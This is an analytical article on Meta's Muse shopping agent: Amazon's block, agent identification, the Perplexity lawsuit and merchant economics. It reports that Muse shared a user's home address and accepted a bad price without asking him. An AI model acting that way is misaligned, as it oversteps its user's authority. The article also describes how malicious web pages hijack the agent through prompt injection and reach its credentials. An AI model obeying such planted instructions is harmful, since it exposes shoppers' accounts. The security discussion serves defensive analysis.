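PPC Land goes further, describing browser mode as "designed to be indistinguishable from a person at a form". That may overstate Meta's intentions at launch. A browser sends its standard user-agent string unless somebody changes it, and some websites work badly with software they don't recognise. By December, though, Meta had known about Amazon's complaint for more than ten weeks, so if Muse still doesn't identify itself, Meta has chosen to leave it that way.

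Meta has a reason not to identify Muse to stores, because a store can block a named agent with a single rule. Juozas Kaziukėnas expected most website operators to use such a rule. If he is right, Muse would lose access to many shops by identifying itself, at least until Meta reached agreements with them.

Muse resembles software that merchants already have good reason to block. Brent W Peterson's comparison with spam bots fits one kind of fraud especially well, in which criminals use bots to try stolen card numbers at small shops. The shop may pay a fee for each attempt. Muse can look much the same to the shop, because it is also an automated visitor that arrives, types a card number the shop has never seen and leaves. Link's single-use cards may strengthen the resemblance, since every order comes with a new number.

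Peterson argued that merchants can't separate a buying agent from a scraper unless the agent uses an interface that identifies it. Large stores can do somewhat better, as Amazon did when it recognised Muse well enough to show its users a pop-up. A shop with two employees mostly relies on what its software supplier provides. The supplier's job is also difficult, because automated software made 53% of web requests by July 2026, according to PPC Land, and the defences that block harmful bots also block legitimate buyers.

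The disagreement is mostly about browser mode, since Shopify labels orders from Meta's direct checkout. With Link, Stripe knows that an agent is paying, but it didn't say in its announcement whether it tells the store.

Anyone with a website and a Muse account could easily investigate this dispute by sending the agent to a page and reading the server's log, which would show the user-agent string and the network address. Amazon must have many such records, but neither Amazon nor Meta appears to have published one.

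### How an agent could prove who runs it

An agent's operator can solve the problem of copied names with signed web requests. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers details such as the store's address and the time. The store checks the signature with the published key. A scraper that copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from an earlier request soon expires.

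The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised a way of signing web requests in 2024. OpenAI adopted it for ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Meta could use the same standard for Muse. But stores may still refuse an agent that signs its requests. TechRadar's reviewer found that OpenAI's agent couldn't shop on Amazon either.

The card networks have their own schemes. The news site Forkast lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE as rivals to become the standard for agents that handle money. Visa's scheme uses signed requests to show a store that it is dealing with an agent Visa has approved. Mastercard's, as its name suggests, focuses more on proving what the shopper authorised. A store might want both, since knowing that Meta runs an agent doesn't prove that a particular customer asked it to buy $900 headphones.

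It is unclear how many stores check for any of this. PPC Land wrote in September that no widely adopted mechanism could distinguish a customer's agent from a scraper. Some of the basic work is recent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, set up a working group on authentication for agents in April 2026, according to Forkast. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is working with Consumer Reports on how to authenticate agents, limit what they can access and hold someone accountable for their actions. In July, Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, joined an agent-identity scheme run by the credit-reporting company Experian. A small merchant choosing a scheme in 2026 could easily pick one that Muse never supports.

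Even if every agent signed its requests, a malicious page could take control of Muse, which would still sign correctly, and a store would have no reason to doubt the requests. A store that trusts Muse's signature therefore also trusts Meta to keep the agent and its credentials secure.

### What Meta's promise about passwords covers

Meta promises that Muse can use credentials without seeing them, but this promise covers the AI agent, not the machine it runs on. Meta also says in its launch post that the user's dedicated cloud computer holds the credentials for connected services, which confirms part of what Amazon complained about.

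Hiding passwords from the agent is still worthwhile, because an AI model can't reveal a password it has never read, even if a web page tricks it into trying. But the model can still use the password, so someone who manipulated Muse into logging in and placing an order would not need to know it.

Logging in creates another risk, because the website normally gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the person signed in. Someone who copies the cookie may be able to enter the account without the password until the session ends. Meta's launch post doesn't mention session cookies, so it's unclear whether Meta protects them as carefully as passwords.

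How much an intruder could take depends on how Muse pays. The last row below assumes that Kaziukėnas was right about the Shopify route.

| Way of paying | What Muse's cloud computer may hold | What the store or its payment company receives | What an intruder might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser mode with a saved card | The card number and perhaps a store login | The real card number | A reusable card and access to the store account |
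| Browser mode with a Link card | A single-use card number and perhaps a store login | The single-use number | Little from the card, but still access to the store account |
| Link at a store that accepts it | A connection to the shopper's Link account | A payment that Link has authorised | A way to request payments, which the shopper should still have to approve |
| Shop Pay through Shopify | A payment token and probably a connection to Shop Pay | A paid order | Probably much the same as with Link |

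Link removes most of the risk to a shopper's card, but it doesn't protect store passwords. Amazon customers need an account to order. At a typical Shopify store, Muse can check out as a guest, so there may be no password to steal. Amazon therefore has more reason than most Shopify merchants to worry about credentials, even setting aside its commercial interest in keeping Muse out.

### Security flaws before and after the launch

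In the weeks before Muse launched, Meta's engineers found several serious flaws. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one could have let a malicious user break out of Muse's cloud computer and reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The company told Mark Zuckerberg about this, and security teams worked nights and weekends on fixes.

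Koebler relied on internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta. The source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That prediction deserves less weight than the documents, which include a post by three Meta executives about a "sudden spike" in reports of such escapes. According to the post, dated 18 September, the work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch on 8 September.

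Koebler notes that a late security push isn't necessarily unusual for a major product. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". Meta's own staff also found these flaws before the public could use the product, which counts in the company's favour. The flaw Koebler describes in most detail threatened Meta's databases more directly than shoppers' cards, although escapes of this kind can also expose other users' machines.

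Outside researchers found more problems after the launch. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) described a flaw in Muse's Mac app that could let malicious software take over the user's session with the assistant. The software had to be running on the Mac already, and such software can usually do a lot of damage without Muse.

A flaw disclosed later that month was more worrying because it could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud computer. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says an outside researcher reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports. Meta responded in part by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. The warning may help users decide what to connect, but they are still responsible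 for a risk they can't measure.

The finding most relevant to Meta's promise came in November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reported that the security firm NebuSec had shown in a laboratory that a malicious web page could take a user's chats and memories without triggering an approval prompt. NebuSec also showed that an extended attack could reach the stored credentials. It did not get into other users' machines. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

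Meta's promise held in the test if read literally, because the AI agent still did not need to see the passwords. Few shoppers would read it that way. They want to know whether somebody could steal their login, and for a time somebody apparently could. NebuSec also concluded that each of Muse's controls had worked as designed, which is more troubling than a single broken control because it suggests a gap in the design itself. The attack did stay on one user's machine, which was an important limit on the damage.

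None of these reports describes a criminal stealing a real shopper's credentials. The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of how secure Muse is compared with other agents, because researchers look hardest at popular products and Meta pays them to find flaws. According to Sheasha, Meta opened its bounty programme to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to $300,000. A less popular agent might have just as many flaws that nobody has reported.

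### Prompt injection remains unsolved

An AI agent reads instructions and untrusted web pages through the same model, and fixing individual flaws won't remove that weakness. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, like many competing models, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent. The report covers an earlier version of the model, so the agent's resistance may have improved since then. Meta published a post about version 1.3 six days before Muse launched, but didn't state which version the agent uses.

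Meta's researchers had already worked on the problem. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) called prompt injection a significant threat and released an open model with a built-in defence. They wrote that such defences, which train the model itself to resist planted instructions, had been highly effective. Sheasha says that Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection, but that any such agent will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests it does not think training has solved the problem.

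A "strong" defence may not be enough to protect shoppers. If it stopped 99% of planted instructions, an attacker who put one on pages that Muse opened 100,000 times would still succeed about 1,000 times. Meta therefore also relies on Sentinel and on the shopper's approval.

### Would a shopper notice a bad order?

Meta limits approval requests because people who see too many stop reading them, which is a sound reason. But this approach relies heavily on Meta to judge correctly which actions are hard enough to undo that they need approval.

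Some early reports suggest that Muse has got this wrong. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and later learned that it had agreed to a bad price and given the buyer his home address. The buyer drove for half an hour and left without the keyboard because Muse hadn't told the man that anyone had come. This is one user's story about a sale, so it is weak evidence about purchases. But the man can't take back his address, and he apparently had no chance to refuse before Muse shared it.

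People may also approve more than they realise. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a Reuters test in which Muse could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without connecting to it. Muse got them through Android notifications and Mac permissions. A user who let an assistant read notifications might not realise that this included private chats.

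The same kind of permission could weaken a payment safeguard. Banks often send a one-time code to a customer's phone to confirm that the customer is present. If Muse can read the notification, it may be able to read the code too. The shopper wouldn't have to type it in, but the code would no longer show the bank that a person was involved. None of the reports describes Muse doing this.

When the approval card does appear, shoppers will probably notice some errors much more easily than others. A shopper who wants size 10 can easily correct "size 9", provided the card shows the size. An $89 price for shoes that should cost $80 is easier to miss. Manipulation that happens earlier may be almost impossible to notice. If text hidden on a web page causes Muse to recommend an inferior pair of shoes, the product, price and delivery address on the card could all match the purchase, and the shopper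 would approve it without knowing why Muse had chosen that pair.

An approval rate like the 93% for Claude Code is not enough to determine how well shoppers check their orders. If 20 out of 1,000 approval cards showed a wrong order, shoppers who caught every mistake would approve 98% of the cards, only two percentage points less than shoppers who approved every card without reading it.

A more useful experiment would put known mistakes into some orders and count how many shoppers press Deny. It could also vary the number of prompts, to test Meta's belief that people check more carefully when it asks them less often. Meta is well placed to run this experiment, but neither Meta nor Amazon appears to have published one. Approval is still a sensible precaution, but nobody yet knows how well it works, and it can't stop an attack that never triggers a prompt.

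### What would settle the dispute

Meta could resolve the complaint about identification fairly quickly by publishing a name for Muse's browser and signing its requests, so that stores could verify which requests come from Muse. Amazon might still block the agent, but it could no longer object that it can't identify Muse.

Checking whether Muse keeps shoppers' credentials safe would take an outside audit. The auditors should try to reach stored passwords, payment details and session cookies from a malicious page, and publish which attempts worked and which failed. NebuSec's research is the closest to such an audit so far, and Meta could make it more useful by confirming which weaknesses it has fixed. An audit would cover only the version of Muse tested, so Meta would need a new one as the software changed.

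The planned Muse Confidential VM would address a different worry, that Meta itself could look inside a user's machine. It may protect much less against a malicious page that Muse opens, because Muse must be able to use the user's credentials while it works.

Data on incidents would help most. If fraud and disputed payments were no more common among Muse's orders than among similar orders placed by people, Amazon's security argument would be much weaker. Stripe could probably make that comparison for Link, since it handles both kinds of payment. Amazon would find it harder for its own store because it would first have to identify Muse's orders.

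## Is the shopper's permission enough in law?

A customer who gives Muse their Amazon password is entitled to use that account, but Amazon has told Meta to keep Muse out of its store. US courts have not settled whether the customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a similar case over Perplexity's shopping agent. An appeals court overturned that ruling in August, but its reasoning may not help Meta because it depended on Perplexity's agent running on the shopper's own computer.

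Neither court suggested that a store has to serve software it doesn't want, and Amazon didn't need permission to block Muse. The legal question is what a store can do to an agent's maker if the agent keeps visiting against the store's wishes.

### Access "without authorization"

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet is "protected". Breaking this law can also be a crime, so courts are wary of reading it broadly.

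Breaking a store's terms of use isn't automatically hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because no part of the database was off limits to him. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites the Court's warning that punishing every breach of a website's terms would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

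The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and seven other western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that copying public web pages is not access without authorization. By that reasoning, Muse could probably compare prices on Amazon's public product pages without violating the statute. It is less clear whether Muse could lawfully place an order, because that requires a login.

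The other case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), concerned a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. Its users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts, but Facebook had told it by letter to stop. Facebook, now called Meta, won. The court held that breaching Facebook's terms did not by itself make the company's access unauthorized, but that the company had no authorization once Facebook had expressly refused it. This is the best precedent for a store that wants to refuse an agent its customers have permitted.

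### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon reportedly first asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to its store about a year before suing. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, called the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the Assistant and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

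Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules by entering password-protected accounts and, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, posing as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity had declined to give the Assistant a name that stores could see. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon acknowledged it would have used such a name to block the Assistant. This helps explain Perplexity's refusal but does not necessarily excuse it.

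Perplexity had two defences, which answer different parts of the statute. The first, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* summarises it, was that an agent inherits its user's permissions, which would mean Perplexity entered Amazon's computers with authorization. The second was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), which would mean Perplexity didn't enter them and needed no authorization.

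Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives. Ryan, in *Should Amazon Be Banning AI Shopping Agents From its Platform?*, quotes its argument that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. Whether a store has authorized an agent doesn't depend on whether it had a good reason for refusing, though Perplexity may well be right about Amazon's motives.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Comet lacked authorization even with its users' permission, and that Amazon was likely to win, though she called the question close. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to delete the customer data the agents had collected from accounts.

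In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, Kieran McCarthy complained that the order did not address whether an agent should count as a browser or as a human assistant. Perplexity appealed the day after the order. On 17 March, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (Weld, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had suspended the order during the appeal, so it was in force for about a week at most.

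At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a wire report on Stockopedia.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, Tung and two other judges unanimously threw out the injunction. They accepted Perplexity's argument about access, so they did not have to decide whether a shopper's permission is enough. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also distinguishes these two issues. Only Judge Chesney's court has ruled on permission in this case, in an order that no longer stands.

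The judges first described how Comet works. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges took much of this description from a brief by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and others.

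Amazon argued that Perplexity had still accessed Amazon's computers by using the Assistant. The judges disagreed because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which can be a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. They wrote that "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon with its help.

That doesn't fully answer Amazon, because even if the Assistant is a tool and not a person, it matters who was using it. The shopper gives the Assistant its task, but Perplexity's servers determine the steps. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers, but they did not say how much more would. Goldman, in a comment published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, wrote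 that companies that cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" will become legally responsible.

The court's concern for shoppers is more persuasive. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, the shoppers who sent it there might be guilty of helping, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

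The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had warned that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought shoppers would probably blame the Assistant for that. They found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

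On 18 August Amazon asked the judges to reconsider. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" in their secure systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

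The lawsuit continues because the ruling covered only the temporary order. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse. Constantin reported that Amazon accused Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation probably concerns whether those servers ever contacted Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that they did, it will undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

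### Muse runs on Meta's computers

When Muse opens an Amazon page in browser mode, the request comes from a computer in Meta's cloud, so it would be hard to say of Meta, as was said of Perplexity, that it "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers." Cooley warned after the ruling that agents which don't use the shopper's computer as a relay carry more legal risk, and WSGR Data Advisor told companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Both descriptions fit Muse, although it launched a month later and neither was writing about it.

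Meta's best reply is that each user's Muse Secure VM effectively belongs to that user. A person who shops on a remote desktop also uses a computer in someone else's data centre, and few people would say that the data centre's owner was shopping.

Meta could also cite *Cablevision*, a case about a cable company that recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A Muse user who presses Allow has a fairly similar claim to be the buyer. But *Cablevision* was about copyright, and Muse does much more than a recorder between the button press and the result.

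Amazon would answer that a person using a remote desktop controls the mouse. That person chooses the steps, although somebody else's computer makes the requests. With Comet, Perplexity's AI chose the steps, but the shopper's own computer made the requests. With Muse, Meta's model chooses the steps and Meta's computer carries them out. Meta can also technically look inside that computer. The planned Muse Confidential VM is meant to prevent this, so it might improve Meta's legal position as well as its users' privacy.

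Goldman's other example is better for Amazon. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts remain murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped by relaying their requests through its own network addresses. Muse's requests also come from Meta's network.

How much the user directs the agent could also matter. Cooley notes that a company with greater control over its agent might count as accessing a site itself. If a shopper asks for a particular pair of headphones and approves the price, Muse acts much as the Assistant did. If Muse checks the shopper's Amazon account overnight because it infers that printer ink is probably running low, the shopper has directed much less, and Meta could lose an argument about that purchase even if it won one about the headphones.

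The court described the Assistant as a tool and worried about turning shoppers into criminals. Both points should apply equally to Muse, because shoppers do the same thing in both cases and most of them probably don't know where their agent runs. A judge who found the concern for shoppers more convincing than the details of Comet's design might well side with Meta, but Amazon still has a noticeably better claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

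If a court decided that Meta does access Amazon's computers, it would have to rule on whether the shopper's permission is enough. *Power Ventures* would then help Amazon, which asked Meta to leave and was refused. Meta would have to explain why the rule it won in that case for Facebook shouldn't also protect Amazon. In *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, Gruber (2026) suspects that Meta also stops other companies' agents from using Facebook and Instagram. If so, Meta may not want a broad ruling that a user's permission is enough.

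Gruber also asks how Muse differs from a human assistant, whom Amazon wouldn't stop from shopping for an employer. That is a good question about fairness, but the comparison could hurt Meta in court. Perplexity won because its agent, unlike a human assistant, is not a person and so could not access a computer in the statute's sense. Amazon had already pointed out that Perplexity described its Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. If sued, Meta would probably want to call its personal agent a kind of browser.

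### Amazon's terms of use

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The pop-up that Muse's users saw relied on those terms. Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who ignored the pop-up, which would be a serious threat to someone with years of orders and a Prime subscription. Suing that customer would make little sense, because one order does hardly any damage and the publicity would be terrible.

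Amazon would find it harder to use its terms against Meta, because the contract the pop-up mentions is with Amazon's customers. It would have to show that Meta had also accepted the terms, or that Meta had wrongfully led customers to break them (tortious interference). WSGR Data Advisor lists other claims that the ruling left open, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, in this case servers). If Meta altered Muse to get past Amazon's block, Amazon could also try suing under the part of copyright law that forbids circumventing technical protections.

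Claims like these can succeed even when a claim under the hacking statute fails. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that after hiQ won its argument about public pages, a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. LinkedIn won partly because hiQ had used fake profiles, which nobody has accused Muse of doing.

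Goldman is uneasy about relying on such terms. If every website could forbid ordinary tools in its small print, people would risk breaking a contract whenever they didn't read the terms. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support them. A sensible compromise might be to enforce a refusal that a store sends directly to the agent's maker, such as Amazon's request to Meta, and to give much less weight to a sentence buried in the terms.

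### Why orders through Shopify are different

If Muse buys through Shopify's direct checkout, the shopper and the store's platform have both agreed to it. Muse uses functions that Shopify offers to approved agents, so a claim that Meta accessed the store without authorization would be unlikely to succeed. A merchant might object that it never knowingly agreed, because Shopify had enrolled it by default. That could support a complaint about Shopify's terms, but it would hardly show that Meta's access was unauthorized.

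The same question arises if a merchant switches Meta off and Muse visits the store's website in browser mode instead. The merchant would be in a similar position to Amazon, but would have fewer lawyers. After *hiQ*, its hacking claim would be weaker than Amazon's if Muse can check out as a guest. The merchant could write a ban into its terms and send Meta a letter, but blocking the agent would probably be cheaper.

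### Who is bound by a mistaken order

Suppose a shopper asks Muse for one $45 mug from a pottery, and Muse orders four, for $180. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Neither the pottery nor the shopper can treat the order as void just because Muse placed it.

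If the approval card showed four mugs and the shopper pressed Allow, the shopper is almost certainly bound. The outcome is less clear if the card showed one mug and Muse ordered four. The federal E-Sign Act recognises contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The pottery would argue that it received an ordinary order from software the shopper had chosen, and the shopper would argue that the approval covered only one mug.

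The 1999 model law lets a person undo an error made while dealing with someone else's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. Here the shopper's own agent made the error, so the rule doesn't clearly apply.

Calling Muse a tool helps Meta on the question of access but could make the shopper's position worse. People are usually responsible for what they do with their tools, and a pottery that filled the order in good faith has a reasonable claim to be paid. But people can also sue the maker of a faulty tool. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. A shopper who wanted Meta to pay would first have to overcome any limits on liability in Muse's terms.

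Most people would return the three mugs. As the merchant of record, the pottery handles the refund under its own returns policy, and it may lose the postage both ways. If it refuses, the shopper can dispute the payment with the bank. But for debit cards, federal rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card details to whoever made it and hadn't since told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Meta might count as that person, but the rules predate AI agents, and a bank could reasonably decide either way.

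Merchants have less protection than the simple refund process suggests. If Muse made the same mistake with fifty customers, the pottery could not recover its costs from Shopify, which disclaims responsibility for Meta's conduct. It would have to recover them under Meta's seller terms or absorb them. Neither company appears to have explained publicly who pays when the agent causes the error. A merchant with fragile or expensive goods should probably try to find out before leaving direct checkout on.

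### Legislation

Congress could settle much of this by stating whether a customer's permission is enough and whether an agent must identify itself. It does not appear to have done so in 2026. Ropes & Gray wrote in August that federal and state interest in laws that address AI agents directly was growing, but named no bill.

Any such bill would probably attract heavy lobbying. According to SCC Online, those who filed briefs in the Perplexity case include trade associations for retailers, airlines, news publishers and software companies, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. A rule written for shopping would also affect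 anyone who sends an agent to check in for a flight or read the news.

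## Who keeps the customer and who earns from the sale

Meta has long wanted a larger role in purchases that start on its apps, but before Muse it earned money mostly from the ads that preceded them. Muse can choose the product and place the order. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October 2026 that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Until it does, Shopify merchants appear to pay Meta nothing for orders through direct checkout, so Muse may look cheaper now than it will later.

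### What Meta tried before Muse

Instagram began letting American shoppers pay inside its app in March 2019, starting with about twenty brands. Facebook Shops followed in May 2020 and gave merchants a free storefront on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2021 Shopify brought its payment service, Shop Pay, to its merchants' shops on both apps, more than five years before Tobi Lütke announced it for Muse.

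In 2025 Meta began replacing in-app checkout with checkout on merchants' own websites. In-app checkout was a burden for merchants, who had to manage a second checkout with its own rules, and it covered only products that people had come across on Facebook or Instagram. The change left Meta with its usual business, in which merchants pay for advertisements and shoppers click through to the merchants' websites to buy.

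In early 2026, Zuckerberg promised AI shopping tools that would find people "just the right set of products from the businesses in our catalog", according to TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026*. In June, Meta expanded Business Agent, which answers a business's customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. According to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), the agent can recommend products, close sales and connect to systems including Shopify. More than a million businesses were already using Business Agent, which was free at first, with paid subscriptions to follow.

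Business Agent works for the seller and can help a shopper only after the shopper contacts the business. The UCP-based checkout that Shopify and Meta planned for advertisements would have reduced the steps between seeing an advertisement and paying, but the shopper would still have chosen the product.

Muse acts on the buyer's behalf. Meta's software can now compare stores, pick one and buy from it, even if the store has never advertised with Meta. This is a larger change than taking the payment, which Instagram already did in 2019. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, points out that choosing the store gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend their money.

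Meta could end up supplying software to both sides of a sale. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, reports that Zuckerberg told analysts buying something would in future mean more than visiting a business's website. "It's talking to their agent," he said. If that agent is Meta Business Agent, the merchant pays Meta a subscription for help with selling, while Muse is supposed to get the shopper the best deal. Meta would then have to show that neither agent favours the side that brings in more money.

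### How the three companies make money

Shopify's merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo reported, and Shopify earned $3.742 billion in revenue, or about $3.14 for every $100 sold. Merchants' subscription plans were worth $230 million a month at the end of September, or roughly $690 million a quarter, which is less than a fifth of Shopify's revenue. Most of the rest rises and falls with merchants' sales, mainly through payment processing. After the direct costs of providing its services, Shopify's gross profit was about $1.49 per $100 sold.

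According to Purva, Shopify adds no selling fee to orders through Meta's direct checkout, and its managers have said of sales through agents, "There's no new fees. There's no separate pricing." But Ehsan (2026) notes in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* that this remark was about Shopify's own agent services, not the arrangement with Meta. The remark therefore does not guarantee that Meta won't charge.

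Meta depends far more on advertising than Shopify does on any one kind of fee. Its revenue rose 26% to $64.60 billion in the third quarter (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), and $63.1 billion of that, about 98%, came from advertising. Meta's apps earned another $1.1 billion, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, according to an abridged translation of the earnings call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Muse came out only three weeks before the quarter ended, so its subscriptions can't have contributed much.

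Muse is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg said Meta would start earning from it "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", which is to build a large audience first and make money later. Meta expects to use computing power at least ten times as efficiently within a year and thinks Muse could become highly profitable within a few years. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million for the second quarter, and by the third it had fallen to minus $2.1 billion. Much of the company's spending goes on data centres that serve all its products, so the shortfall doesn't show how much Muse costs.

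Amazon earns money from sales and from advertising to shoppers before they buy. In 2025 it took in about $170 billion from services to independent sellers, including commissions and delivery, and nearly $70 billion from advertising. Much of the advertising is sponsored products in its search results, and sellers pay when someone clicks on one. If a shopper asks Muse for a kettle and it skips the sponsored ones to buy the one with the best reviews, Amazon still gets its commission, but no seller pays it for an ad click.

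### A $100 lamp, sold three ways

Suppose a small American merchant sells a lamp for $100 with free delivery. Shopify's standard rate for online card payments on its Basic plan is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20 for the lamp. Amazon's commission, which it calls a referral fee, is 15% in most categories and includes payment processing. The example assumes the merchant ships the lamp in every case, and it leaves out sales tax, returns and monthly plan fees.

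The cost of the Meta advertisement is an assumption, because Meta sells advertising by auction. If each click costs 50 cents and one visitor in fifty buys, the merchant spends $25 on clicks for each lamp it sells. In the example, the buyers on Muse and Amazon find the lamp without an advertisement.

| | Merchant's website after a Meta ad | Muse with Shop Pay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta receives | $25.00 | Nothing yet | Nothing |
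| Shopify receives, before paying banks and card networks | $3.20 | $3.20 | Nothing |
| Amazon receives | Nothing | Nothing | $15.00 |
| The merchant has left for the lamp, postage and profit | $71.80 | $96.80 | $85.00 |
| The merchant learns | The order, the buyer's contact details and much of what the buyer did on the site | The order and the buyer's contact details | The order and a delivery address, with limits on contacting the buyer |
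| Meta learns | Which ad the buyer clicked and, if the merchant reports it, the purchase | What the buyer asked for, what Muse considered and what it bought | Usually little |
| Shopify or Amazon learns | Shopify sees the checkout and payment | Shopify sees the catalogue search, checkout and payment | Amazon sees the buyer's searches, page views and order |

The merchant keeps the most money on a sale through Muse, but the comparison overstates Muse's advantage. The $25 spent on advertising is the cost of finding a new customer who wants a lamp. A returning customer who types in the merchant's web address costs the merchant only $3.20, the same as a customer who buys through Muse. The result also depends heavily on the price of a click. If clicks cost $1 each, the merchant would keep $46.80 from an order that came through an advertisement.

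Many Amazon sellers also pay for advertising. If a click costs $1 and one in ten clicks leads to a sale, the seller pays another $10 per sale. Amazon then receives $25 and the seller keeps $75, close to what it keeps after a Meta advertisement.

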